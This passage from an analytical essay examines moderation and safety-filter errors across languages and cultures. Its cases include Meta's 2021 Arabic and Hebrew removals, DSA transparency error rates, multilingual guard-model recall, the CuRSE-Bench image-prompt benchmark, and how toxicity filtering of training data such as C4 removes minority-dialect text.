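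Platforms can relax narrow content rules under pressure. BetaNews' *Oversight Board recommends Meta change its policies* describes the "free the nipple" campaign, which demanded that Facebook stop removing pictures of breastfeeding women. By 2020 Instagram's guidelines allowed photographs of women "actively breastfeeding", and the 2025 rule exempts nipples in a breastfeeding context. After a rule changes like this, removals that were once correct become false positives, even if the classifier stays the same.

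### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

Meta's content removals during the May 2021 fighting between Israel and Hamas involved both kinds of failure and a missing filter. The Oversight Board asked for an independent review of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta hired the consultancy BSR, which interviewed staff and affected people, examined internal data and individual cases, and published its findings in September 2022.

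BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, and left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. The finding about Hebrew rests on weaker evidence, because Meta had no measure of the violations it missed. Meta also wrongly penalised some Israeli accounts, and left up some incitement against Israelis and some praise of Hamas.

This is partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew. Hebrew-speaking users therefore avoided wrongful removals by such a classifier, but people targeted by hostile speech in Hebrew lacked its protection. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis.

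Some of the Arabic errors came from misread rules. BSR also thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, which is less common than other dialects. Human reviewers had labelled the training data, and some may not have understood the dialect, so the classifiers could have learned their mistakes. The system may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. In the most visible error, a worker at an outside contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that named the Al Aqsa Brigade, a militant group. This put #AlAqsa on a blocklist and hid it from search, although people were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

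Other removals followed from Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, which draws on US terrorist designations. BSR said these designations focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. The policy banned praise of Hamas and made no exception for its role as the government of Gaza. Palestinians were therefore more likely than Israelis to break the rule while discussing their own politics, and breaking it carried heavier penalties than most violations.

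BSR warned that nobody knew what the correct rates of removal would have been. The difficulty is easy to see from a simple identity:

wrong removals per user = harmless posts per user × false positive rate

BSR's data indicated that Meta wrongly removed more posts per user in Arabic than in Hebrew. This could reflect a higher false positive rate for Arabic, or Arabic speakers posting more during the crisis. BSR also had no data on how often posts in either language broke the rules. It listed dialect as a possible cause for Meta to investigate, which is plausible and fits the tests of Egyptian Arabic and English dialects on other filters.

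BSR's review of Meta found no intentional bias. Human Rights Watch and other groups (2022) welcomed the review in a joint statement but described Meta's actions as "constant and deliberate". The incomplete set of classifiers and the policy built on US law that the review describes would produce a lopsided result even if every employee were neutral.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four already completed by the time of the review. Since November 2024, a system has directed Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no before-and-after figures. It dropped a proposal to track how much hate speech targets each group, which would have helped measure under-blocking. It also dropped a proposal to give users more specific reasons for penalties, though it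 says it already does so in the vast majority of cases.

### From single cases to rates

These cases show that an error or a narrow rule affected somebody, and most show how, but they don't show how often this happens. The Board sees a post only if a user persists through the appeals or Meta refers the case, and it picks cases that raise important questions. The Botocudo photograph made the news because a government ministry had posted it. People who give up after the first notice usually leave no public record.

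None of the cases comes from an image generator. Errors there are harder to document because a refused prompt leaves no picture for outsiders to compare with the rule, as a deleted post does. A generator with a rule like Meta's would refuse to draw Himba women accurately or would draw them covered up, and either result would count as correct in a test against the generator's own policy.

### Error rates in European transparency reports

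The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish some of the counts needed to calculate error rates. According to the European Commission, the reports must cover the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official language. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template, and the first reports in that format cover the second half of 2025.

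Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 2.88 million removals for adult nudity and sexual activity in the EU in the first half of 2025, and software made 94% of them. The automated share was 49% for hateful conduct and 11% for violence and incitement. Mistakes about nudity are therefore much more likely than mistakes about threats to come from a classifier.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports in the new format from eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram gave error figures for all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven. The LinkedIn count is uncertain because the paper says elsewhere that LinkedIn reported by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave only overall figures. Country figures can't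 show whether a filter works worse in a particular language, because a figure for Germany, for example, combines posts in German with posts in every other language people use there.

At most four of the eight platforms therefore allow a comparison between languages, and only between official ones. Arabic is not an official language of any member state, so the rules do not require a figure for it, although BSR found the most over-enforcement in Arabic. The rules also do not require separate figures for dialects.

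The overall figures are also hard to compare. The last column of the table is the estimated share of tested items that broke the rules.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
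| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

The estimate works as follows. Let *a* be accuracy, *q* precision, *r* recall and *π* the share of items that break the rules. The misses make up *π*(1 − *r*) of all items and the wrong removals *πr*(1 − *q*)/*q*. Together they must equal the error rate, 1 − *a*, so

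*π* = (1 − *a*) / (1 + *r*/*q* − 2*r*)

If each platform computed its accuracy, precision and recall on a single sample, TikTok tested its software almost entirely on material that broke the rules, and YouTube almost entirely on harmless material. Their accuracy figures would therefore mean different things. A filter that blocked nothing would have matched YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that it may reflect an unusual definition rather than the filter's real performance. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one sample, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, which is higher than it reported. Snapchat may have averaged results across countries.

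Even one company's figures can differ. Facebook's precision of 96% implies that 4% of automated removals were wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts global enforcement precision on Facebook at around 91% at the end of June 2026, which implies an error rate of about 9%. The figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different places and periods and probably different kinds of decision, but a reader could quote either as "Facebook's error rate". Both count a removal as correct if it follows Facebook's policy, so removing the Himba pictures under the published nudity rule would count as correct.

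The law allows such differences because it doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that a platform may estimate it by reviewing a sample of removals again, or by counting every removal as correct unless it was successfully appealed. With the second method, a platform can raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals. The template does require platforms to explain their method, so a careful reader can find out which one they used.

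Trujillo and colleagues found that the volumes of moderation decisions platforms reported were unreliable, although the European Commission says the template makes them easy to compare. They checked the reports against a public EU database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service but recorded 0.15 million in the database. YouTube reported 29.95 million such actions on user content but recorded 0.17 million. Facebook's two totals differed by only about 7%.

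Appeals offer a rough check that doesn't depend on the platforms' definitions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a Commission figure of about 165 million contested decisions over two years, of which platforms reversed about 30%. That is not an error rate for all moderation, since people mostly contest decisions they think are wrong. But the reversals do set a minimum. If a platform makes *D* removals and reverses *R* of them, and at most a share *ε* of the reversals were themselves mistakes, then the share of wrong removals is at least

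(1 − *ε*)*R* / *D*

Suppose a platform removes a million posts in one language and reverses 50,000 of those removals, with *ε* at 10%. Then at least 4.5% of the removals were wrong, so the platform can't truthfully claim 96% precision for that language. A low number of reversals doesn't prove that the removals were accurate, because users may not have understood the notice or may have seen no point in appealing. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the check protects groups less when they appeal less, and that it can't be used to test for discrimination.

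## Harms that filters miss in other languages and cultures

Appeals can expose wrongful removals, but users rarely appeal because a filter let something through, so researchers have to collect harmful material and run it through filters to find what they miss. Outside mainstream English, the misses have two main causes. Sometimes developers have too few training examples in a language, so the filter misses insults any speaker would recognise. Meta's lack of a working Hebrew classifier for hostile speech in 2021 was an extreme case, and lower recall on Jamaican English may be a mild one. In other cases, the harm lies in a word, number or gesture that looks ordinary to people without local knowledge. Translating more English training data could help with missed insults, but it would not add local meanings that never appeared in the English data.

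### The same text in different languages

*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) gives two English sentences that differ only in the insult they contain. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.97 to the sentence with a strong English insult and 0.10 to the one with its Hindi equivalent, written in Latin letters. The miss matters because people in India often use the word this way on social media, but the example doesn't show how Perspective scored sentences written entirely in Hindi.

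Perspective also gave a score of only 0.18 to a sentence about "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists that blends "press" and "prostitutes". The score rose to 0.71 when "prostitutes in the press" replaced the insult. The word is built from English, so a shortage of Hindi data can't explain the miss. The training data would have needed examples of how Indians use the word.

The team searched systematically for such words in 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. They picked out words that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets, put the nouns and names into 33 template sentences, and grouped them by their effect on the score. They also recruited 25 raters in each country, who found the words that raised the score only weakly, such as "presstitute" in India, more offensive than those that left it almost unchanged.

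The Nigerian raters partly contradicted the team's expectations. They rated a group of words that the team had expected to be mostly harmless, including "feminist" and "maggot", as slightly more offensive than the group of suspected missed insults. The method also probably undercounts what Perspective missed, because the search began with tweets that Perspective already scored as toxic and would not have found an insult that appears mostly in low-scoring tweets.

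Filters can also flag too much in languages other than English. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) ran Perspective on German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and on English machine translations of them. The median toxicity score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. To check whether translation itself lowered the scores, they repeated the test with Italian tweets, whose scores hardly changed. In a sample of 10,000 German tweets, a site with a removal threshold of 0.7 would have removed about ten times as many in the original German as in translation.

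Summaries of the same Wikipedia pages also scored higher in German than in English, which suggests that the German scores were too high. More than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries were one of a few values, identical to eight decimal places. That looks like a technical fault, but the researchers could not inspect the model to find the cause. Other languages may also be affected. In a small check in *From One to Many* (2024), 34 of 50 hateful sentences scored higher in Portuguese than in English.

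A filter can give German text higher toxicity scores overall and still miss coded abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite work on German-language posts in which Perspective detected antisemitism only at a very basic level. An operator could offset the generally higher scores by setting a higher threshold for German, but that wouldn't help the filter catch abuse that the model scores lower than harmless posts.

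### Hate speech in a day of tweets

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much hate a filter would miss on a real platform, which translated sentences don't show. The study used tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 drawn at random in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English. Three annotators labelled every tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful.

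The researchers measured average precision, which describes how well a model ranks hateful tweets above the rest. Suppose a moderator reads down the list from the highest score, and let *P_k* and *R_k* be the precision and recall after *k* tweets. Then

Average precision = Σ (*R_k* − *R_{k−1}*) *P_k*

It is 100% if every hateful tweet ranks above every non-hateful tweet, and about equal to the share of hateful tweets if the ranking is random.

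Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck's short test sentences, 40% on existing research data sets and only 9.4% on the random tweets. The best model for each language averaged 23.1% across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But the figure for English was 10.1%, slightly below Arabic (10.2%) and Indonesian (11.1%), although English has the most labelled data.

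Part of the gap between languages arises because average precision falls when hateful tweets are rarer, even if the model separates them from harmless tweets equally well. The last column of the table roughly corrects for this by dividing average precision by the share of tweets that are hateful, which is the average precision expected from a random ranking.

| Sample | Hateful share | Best average precision | Multiple of a random ranking |
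|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.0% | 19.3% | 19 |
| English | 0.4% | 10.1% | 25 |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 11.1% | 37 |
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% | 25 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 30.9% | 103 |

By this measure, the best model did better in Indonesian than in German. The gap between languages is clearer by another measure. If moderators reviewed the highest-scoring 10% of tweets, they would find 70% to 90% of the hate in most samples but only 40% in Turkish, which Perspective does not support.

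Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether detection is better in languages with more training data. Across the 12 samples, the number of labelled examples did not significantly predict average precision (correlation −0.47). The match between the groups targeted in research data and those targeted in the real tweets was a better predictor (0.76). Political hate, for example, made up 66% of the hate in the German sample, while religious hate, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% in the Indian sample. A large data set may therefore be of little use if its targets differ from those of the hate people actually post.

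This result doesn't rule out a shortage of data as a cause. All eight languages are widely used on Twitter and already had hate speech data sets, so the study provides little evidence about languages that have almost none. With only 12 samples, differences in the amount of hate could also have influenced the correlations. India, for example, had the highest share of hateful tweets and the highest average precision.

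The Nigerian result suggests that local training can help. A model trained for Nigeria reached 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. Some of that advantage may come from the labels, because the HateDay guidelines drew on the same definition of hate speech as the Nigerian model's training data.

### Guard models by language

Guard models also miss more harmful content in some languages than in others. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested a multilingual guard model on 1,709 conversations, each rendered in 17 languages. The published totals imply a recall of about 93% and a false positive rate of about 6% across all languages. But the model missed 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi (roughly 63 misses), compared with 4.6% in English (roughly 13). The conversations were the same in every language, so their subjects can't explain the difference, although poor translations might. The overall figures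 probably overstate the model's performance, because some of its training data was generated from its failures on this same test.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares the recall of five guard models on English and Russian prompts from the same collection.

| Guard model | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 90.9% | 73.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 90.7% | 92.6% |
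| YuFeng-XGuard | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 91.7% | 95.2% |

Only WildGuard did worse in Russian than in English, with its recall falling by 17 points. The other four did better, so the Russian prompts were probably no harder than the English ones. Too little Russian in WildGuard's training data would explain the drop. This comparison covers only harmful prompts, so it gives no false positive rates.

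Safeguards are sometimes almost as strong in other languages as in English. In the multilingual exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), human annotators judged language models' safeguards to be slightly weaker in other languages, though results varied by type of harm. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of guard models in African languages, every family of models scored highest in English.

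A filter's low detection rate in one language is hard to interpret without its rate in English, because the filter may perform poorly in both. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that the largest ShieldGemma model flagged none of the misinformation prompts in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but it flagged only 6% of the prompts in English.

A more basic limit of many of these tests is that they are translated from English safety data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that this is true of both its own multilingual data and the 17-language test. A translated test can show that a model handles Hindi badly, but it will rarely include a harm that exists only in India.

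In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions, then generated test items directly in each local language instead of translating them. They kept only the items for which at least four of five language models agreed on the label. Native speakers agreed with the final labels 81.6% of the time on average. The drawback is that local regulations define what counts as harm, so the test could count a filter as unsafe for allowing criticism that a government bans.

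### How CuRSE-Bench built its prompts

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tests whether safety systems for image generators miss harm that depends on local meaning. One prompt describes a smiling tourist holding up two fingers with the back of his hand outward, an insult in part of Europe. Another describes a man in a bright green cap next to his wife and her colleague. In part of East Asia, putting a man in a green cap mocks him as a husband whose wife is unfaithful.

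They built the prompts in four steps:

1. A language model drafted entries for symbols, gestures and practices, drawing on sources such as the Anti-Defamation League's database of hate symbols, German intelligence reports and Indian court cases about caste insults. Each entry needed at least two independent sources and had to look unremarkable to outsiders.
2. Two student researchers for each region, at least one of them a native speaker, checked every entry. Their agreement was 0.73 after correction for chance, and disputed readings were left out. This produced 1,452 culture-specific entries.
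3. A language model used each entry to turn standard harmful prompts into everyday scenes. The same model, with different instructions, checked that each scene matched its source, looked harmless to outsiders and stayed within the intended category of harm.
4. Student researchers screened the results. At least one native speaker from the region then reviewed every remaining prompt, and the team dropped any that this reviewer did not confirm as harmful there.

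The final set has 10,709 prompts, about seven for each entry. They cover six regions and ten categories, including hate, politics, religion and fraud. A control set contains 2,648 prompts that people can recognise as harmful without local knowledge, such as one for a slur painted on a family's front door.

The reviewers checked every prompt, which is a strength, but they were 26 volunteers from 12 countries. The three for Europe came from Germany and Poland, and no reviewer came from Japan, although it is part of the East Asian region. In the second step, the student researchers also read an explanation of each entry's meaning before judging it. Their agreement shows that they accepted the documented meaning, but not that they would have noticed it in a picture without being told.

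Jang and colleagues removed dissent, resistance and satire of leaders from the set, even where a state censors them. Their decision to put images of South American folk saints in categories close to crime is harder to defend, because many law-abiding people venerate these saints. They call this coding provisional and plan to consult sources from religious studies. A filter trained on the current labels could learn to block ordinary religious pictures.

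### Persona judges and the culture-blind judge

To measure the effect of local knowledge, the researchers had one language model, Qwen3.5-27B, score every prompt under seven sets of instructions. Six gave it the persona of a cultural anthropologist from one of the regions and a general paragraph about that region's history, taboos and coded references. The seventh, for the "culture-blind" judge, told it to use only widely shared knowledge. In all seven cases, the model received the name of the harm category and rated how strongly the scene belonged to it, from 0 to 10.

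For a prompt *p* about region *r*, the blind gap is the persona judge's score minus the culture-blind judge's score:

Δ(*p*) = *s_r*(*p*) − *s*_blind(*p*)

| Prompts | Judge for the prompt's region | Culture-blind judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-specific | 7.74 | 6.92 | +0.82 |
| Control | 6.63 | 6.65 | −0.02 |

If the personas had simply made the model harsher, scores on the control prompts should have risen too, but they matched. Averaging prompts with the same documented meaning also left the gap at 0.80, so near-duplicates did not create it.

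Political prompts showed a clear gap in every region, from 0.97 in the Middle East to 2.15 in East Asia. For fraud and self-harm, the persona judges gave slightly lower scores than the culture-blind one. By region, the gap was largest for North America (1.25) and smallest for Europe (0.55), so the model was not simply better at recognising Western symbols. Jang and colleagues suggest that many European far-right codes are known worldwide, while the North American set has more obscure ones.

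The seventh judge was less "culture-blind" than its label suggests. It gave the culture-specific prompts an average score of 6.92, slightly higher than the 6.65 it gave the openly harmful controls. The two sets have different mixes of categories, so the averages are not directly comparable, but scenes that looked harmless to this judge should have scored much lower. Telling a model to use general knowledge doesn't remove what it learned in training, and the category name gave it a further hint.

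### The knowledge-swap test

The persona instructions included both regional knowledge and a direction to consider coded and culture-specific meanings, and either could have raised the scores. To separate the two effects, the researchers changed only the paragraph of regional knowledge and kept the East Asian persona and its other instructions the same. The average score on East Asian prompts was 7.67 with East Asian knowledge, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with European knowledge.

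Knowledge of the wrong region lowered the scores, which is good evidence that the content of the paragraph matters. The difference between right and wrong knowledge was largest for religious and sexual prompts, at more than one point. It was close to zero for privacy and disturbing images, whose harm is usually visible without local knowledge.

Much of the 0.95 East Asian gap in Jang and colleagues' main experiment may come from the instruction to look for hidden meanings, although they attribute the gap to cultural knowledge and not to the instruction. The culture-blind judge in that experiment never had the instruction. In the swap test, the version without cultural knowledge kept it, and adding the right knowledge raised the score by only 0.22. In an appendix, they more cautiously attribute the overall gap of 0.82 to the knowledge and the framing together.

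A pilot with 120 prompts is consistent with this. The researchers told all the judges, including the culture-blind one, to consider coded forms of harm, and also warned the persona judges not to inflate their scores. The gap was 0.59 without these instructions and disappeared (−0.10) with them. The team argues that the hint told the culture-blind judge what to look for. Another possibility is that the model could already recognize many of the symbols and needed only a reminder to check for them. Adding such a reminder to a guard model's instructions would be easy to try, though it could also make the model treat harmless scenes as suspicious.

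The match on control prompts was less close with other models. In a test on East Asian prompts, the persona raised GPT-5.5's scores by 0.58 on the culture-specific set and 0.25 on the controls. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the increases were 0.82 and 0.18. The personas still had a larger effect on culture-specific prompts, but they also made both models somewhat harsher in general.

All the judges are language models, and they share whatever picture of a region their training data contains. Native speakers confirmed that the prompts were harmful, but the study did not have people from inside and outside each region score them on the same scale. The gap of 0.82 therefore measures how one model responds to instructions, not how much more harm a person from the region would see than an outsider would.

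The benchmark also leaves out most of the places where language and culture might cause problems together. Every prompt is in English, which helps to separate local meaning from language, but someone in Cairo might well write in Arabic, and a filter could then fail for both reasons. Egypt, which the researchers group with the Middle East, is the only African country included, and Central Asia and Oceania are absent.

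### Existing filters on the same prompts

According to the paper's abstract, the cultural blind spot "persists in deployed moderators". To test this, the researchers ran both sets of prompts through existing filters. The first two rows cover all the prompts, and the last row averages results from five image generators on a smaller sample.

| Filter | Blocked, culture-specific | Blocked, control |
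|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, on the prompt | 54.4% | 50.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's image checker, on the picture | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Prompt filter and image filter combined | 3.7% | 11.9% |

Llama Guard 4 missed nearly half of the culture-specific prompts, but it missed an even larger share of the control prompts, whose harm is obvious. Its low blocking rate therefore does not indicate a particular weakness with cultural harms. It may have done poorly on both sets because it was designed for chatbot conversations. Jang and colleagues caution against drawing a conclusion from the overall rates and rely instead on the differences between categories.

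Llama Guard blocked only 37.1% of the religious prompts, the lowest rate for any culture-specific category. This fits the idea that it misses religious symbols, but the benchmark has no religious controls, so we can't tell whether it would have blocked openly stated religious hatred more often. It blocked 58.2% of the political prompts, which also depend on local meaning and lack controls. For hate, which does have controls, its block rate was 16.5 percentage points higher for culture-specific prompts than for controls.

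Stable Diffusion's checker passed nearly everything in both sets, but it detects little except sexual content. On a separate set of standard harmful prompts, it let through 93.3% of the pictures overall but only 35.8% of those in the sexual category. Because it also passes pictures of handguns, its failure to flag a coded number on a shirt is weak evidence of a cultural blind spot. The generator for the main test, Stable Diffusion 1.4, may also have failed to draw some of the symbols.

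The combined filters come closest to the expected pattern, blocking about 12% of the controls and 4% of the culture-specific prompts. A company that fixed only the cultural gap would still let through about 88% of the obviously harmful control prompts.

Both sets contain only harmful prompts, so CuRSE-Bench cannot measure over-blocking. A filter that rejected every picture of a green cap, a folk saint or two raised fingers would score well on those items. Most requests for such pictures are harmless, so a test of local knowledge would need to include harmless requests too.

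## What filtering does to training data

Correcting a filter on prompts or outputs stops its old mistakes. Mistakes in filtering training data last longer, because correcting the filter doesn't change a model that has already been trained. Some researchers have studied these mistakes by counting what a filter removed. Others have compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, which is stronger evidence, because even a skewed filter might make little difference to how a model behaves.

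### The blocklist behind C4

C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that developers have used to train language models such as T5. Its makers started from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and, among other cleaning steps, dropped every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this step.

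The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%) but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. A single listed word is enough to remove a page, and a long article on medicine or law has more chances to contain one than a short advertisement. When the researchers sorted 100,000 removed pages into clusters by vocabulary, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned science, health, law and politics.

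The dialect comparison used the same model as the 2019 Twitter studies. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. As in those studies, the model may pick out some of the same words as the filter, since the blocklist includes the reclaimed spelling of the N-word.

Only 0.07% of pages in the finished C4 are in this dialect. The removal rate implies that the share would have been about 0.11% without the blocklist. Other cleaning steps may also have removed pages in the dialect. One kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English, but the study did not break down that step's removals by dialect.

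For mentions of identities, Dodge and colleagues calculated pointwise mutual information:

log [ *P*(mention and removal) / (*P*(mention) × *P*(removal)) ]

The result is above zero when the blocklist removes pages mentioning an identity at a higher rate than other pages. Terms for sexual orientation scored highest. Dodge and colleagues read small samples by hand and judged that 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the removals in those samples were defensible, but the blocklist also discarded pages about same-sex marriage. The researchers trained no models, so their warning that models will do worse on text from and about minorities is a prediction.

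### Models trained on filtered text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter model four times, once on all of C4 and once on each of three versions from which they had removed pages scoring above a Perspective threshold. They kept the training settings the same, so differences in behaviour come from the data.

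They measured how well each model predicted a text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words) by its loss:

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *P*(token *i* | earlier tokens)

A higher loss means the model predicts the text less well. The toxicity columns give the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Threshold | Pages kept | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Loss, pages scoring under 0.1 | Loss, pages scoring 0.5 or more |
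|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering clearly made the models less toxic by this measure, and human raters also found less toxicity. But the thresholds were very strict. Only 0.6% of C4's pages score 0.5 or more, so even at a threshold of 0.2, about 96% of the removed pages scored below 0.5. The higher loss on high-scoring pages is partly intended, since a developer wants a model that is bad at writing abuse, but those pages also include any harmless text that Perspective misjudged.

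Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women than for those about men, and more for sentences about minority ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The increase was largest for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68). Filtering also widened an existing gap between tweets in African American English and white-aligned tweets, for which the unfiltered model's losses were 5.53 and 4.77.

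These results link the filter to the model's behaviour, but they don't separate the effect of what the filter removed from the effect of how much it removed. Testing a model trained on a random 22% of C4 would help settle this. Training on less text could plausibly reduce performance more on a rare dialect than on a common one, but it is harder to see why it would do so more on sentences about actresses than on sentences about actors.

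Large gaps in loss are evidence of bias, but a small gap doesn't show that a filter is fair, as Welbl and colleagues show for filters on outputs. If a filter lets any given text through with a probability of at least *ε*, it can't raise the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by more than −ln(*ε*)/*n*. A filter that suppressed 99% of 100-token texts about actresses would therefore raise the loss per token on them by at most 0.046.

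Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) report larger effects in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, mostly from methods that don't change the training data. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Only one works through training data, by training the model further on comments that fewer than 10% of annotators had called toxic. Two steer the model's word choices during generation, and the last picks the least toxic of ten outputs.

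The researchers measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority. As the researchers increased the strength of the other method, perplexity on African American English rose from about three times the white-aligned figure to almost 400 times. The 400 comes from an extreme setting of a steering method, so it isn't evidence about the effect of removing pages from a training set.

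Crowd workers then compared the continuations with those of ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African American English. Workers rated every detoxified model except the further-trained one as less fluent than GPT-2, so the data-based method seems to have harmed fluency the least.

Xu and colleagues blame biased toxicity labels, which is plausible given the 2019 studies, but they didn't repeat the experiment with better labels. They acknowledge that moving from comments to tweets explains some of the loss of quality. Hartmann and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' study for the claim that filtering with Perspective removes minority text from training collections. Dodge and colleagues' counts for a blocklist and Welbl and colleagues' retrained models are more direct evidence on that claim.

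### One tool at every step

Researchers have often used Perspective to choose a model's training data and then to grade the model. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar circular process in which Perspective's scores also serve as labels for training other classifiers and detoxification methods. If Perspective wrongly flags a friendly sentence about gay people, the filter removes it, and a model that writes a similar sentence gets a worse grade. Coded abuse that Perspective misses stays in the training data and doesn't lower the model's grade when the model repeats it. A model can therefore get a good grade by reproducing Perspective's mistakes.

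The problem grows as models improve. Let *π* be the share of a model's outputs that are toxic, *r* the grading tool's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The tool flags this share of the outputs:

*m* = *rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)

Suppose the tool flags 80% of toxic outputs (*r*) and 5% of harmless ones (*f*). When 10% of outputs are toxic, it flags 12.5% of all outputs, and about a third of those flags are wrong. When only 1% are toxic, it flags 5.75%, and 86% of the flags are wrong. At that point, a developer can improve the model's score mainly by stopping it from writing harmless sentences that the tool wrongly flags.

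Welbl and colleagues observed this pattern. After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored as most toxic to be harmless. Of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay". By Perspective's scores, that model was also more likely to produce toxic text after prompts in African American English than after white-aligned ones (22% against 14%). Human raters judged 100 outputs for each dialect and gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error.

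In one experiment, the team tried to avoid this circularity by filtering outputs with a different classifier from the one that graded them. But they trained the filtering classifier on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published and labelled, so the two classifiers probably share some mistakes.

Jigsaw has also retrained Perspective without announcing it, so the same text can get a different score later. *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether a model continues with toxic text, relied on Perspective to decide which openings were toxic. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that rescoring the set in February 2023 reduced the number of toxic openings by 49%, although its counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

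The same researchers rescored old outputs in HELM, a public comparison of 37 language models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd for toxicity, although its text had not changed, because the original ranking had mixed scores from harsher and more lenient versions of Perspective. Changes to Perspective also affect filters. A developer using a threshold of 0.5 would have removed roughly 10,000 of those prompts in 2020 and kept them in 2023.

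### Women in DALL·E 2's training images

The clearest experiment on images comes from OpenAI, whose 2022 *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the data for its image generator. OpenAI set the filters to catch nearly all such pictures because it reasoned that teaching a model more later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures did not break OpenAI's content policy.

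To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material when asked for it. But while the unfiltered version already drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", the filtered version drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

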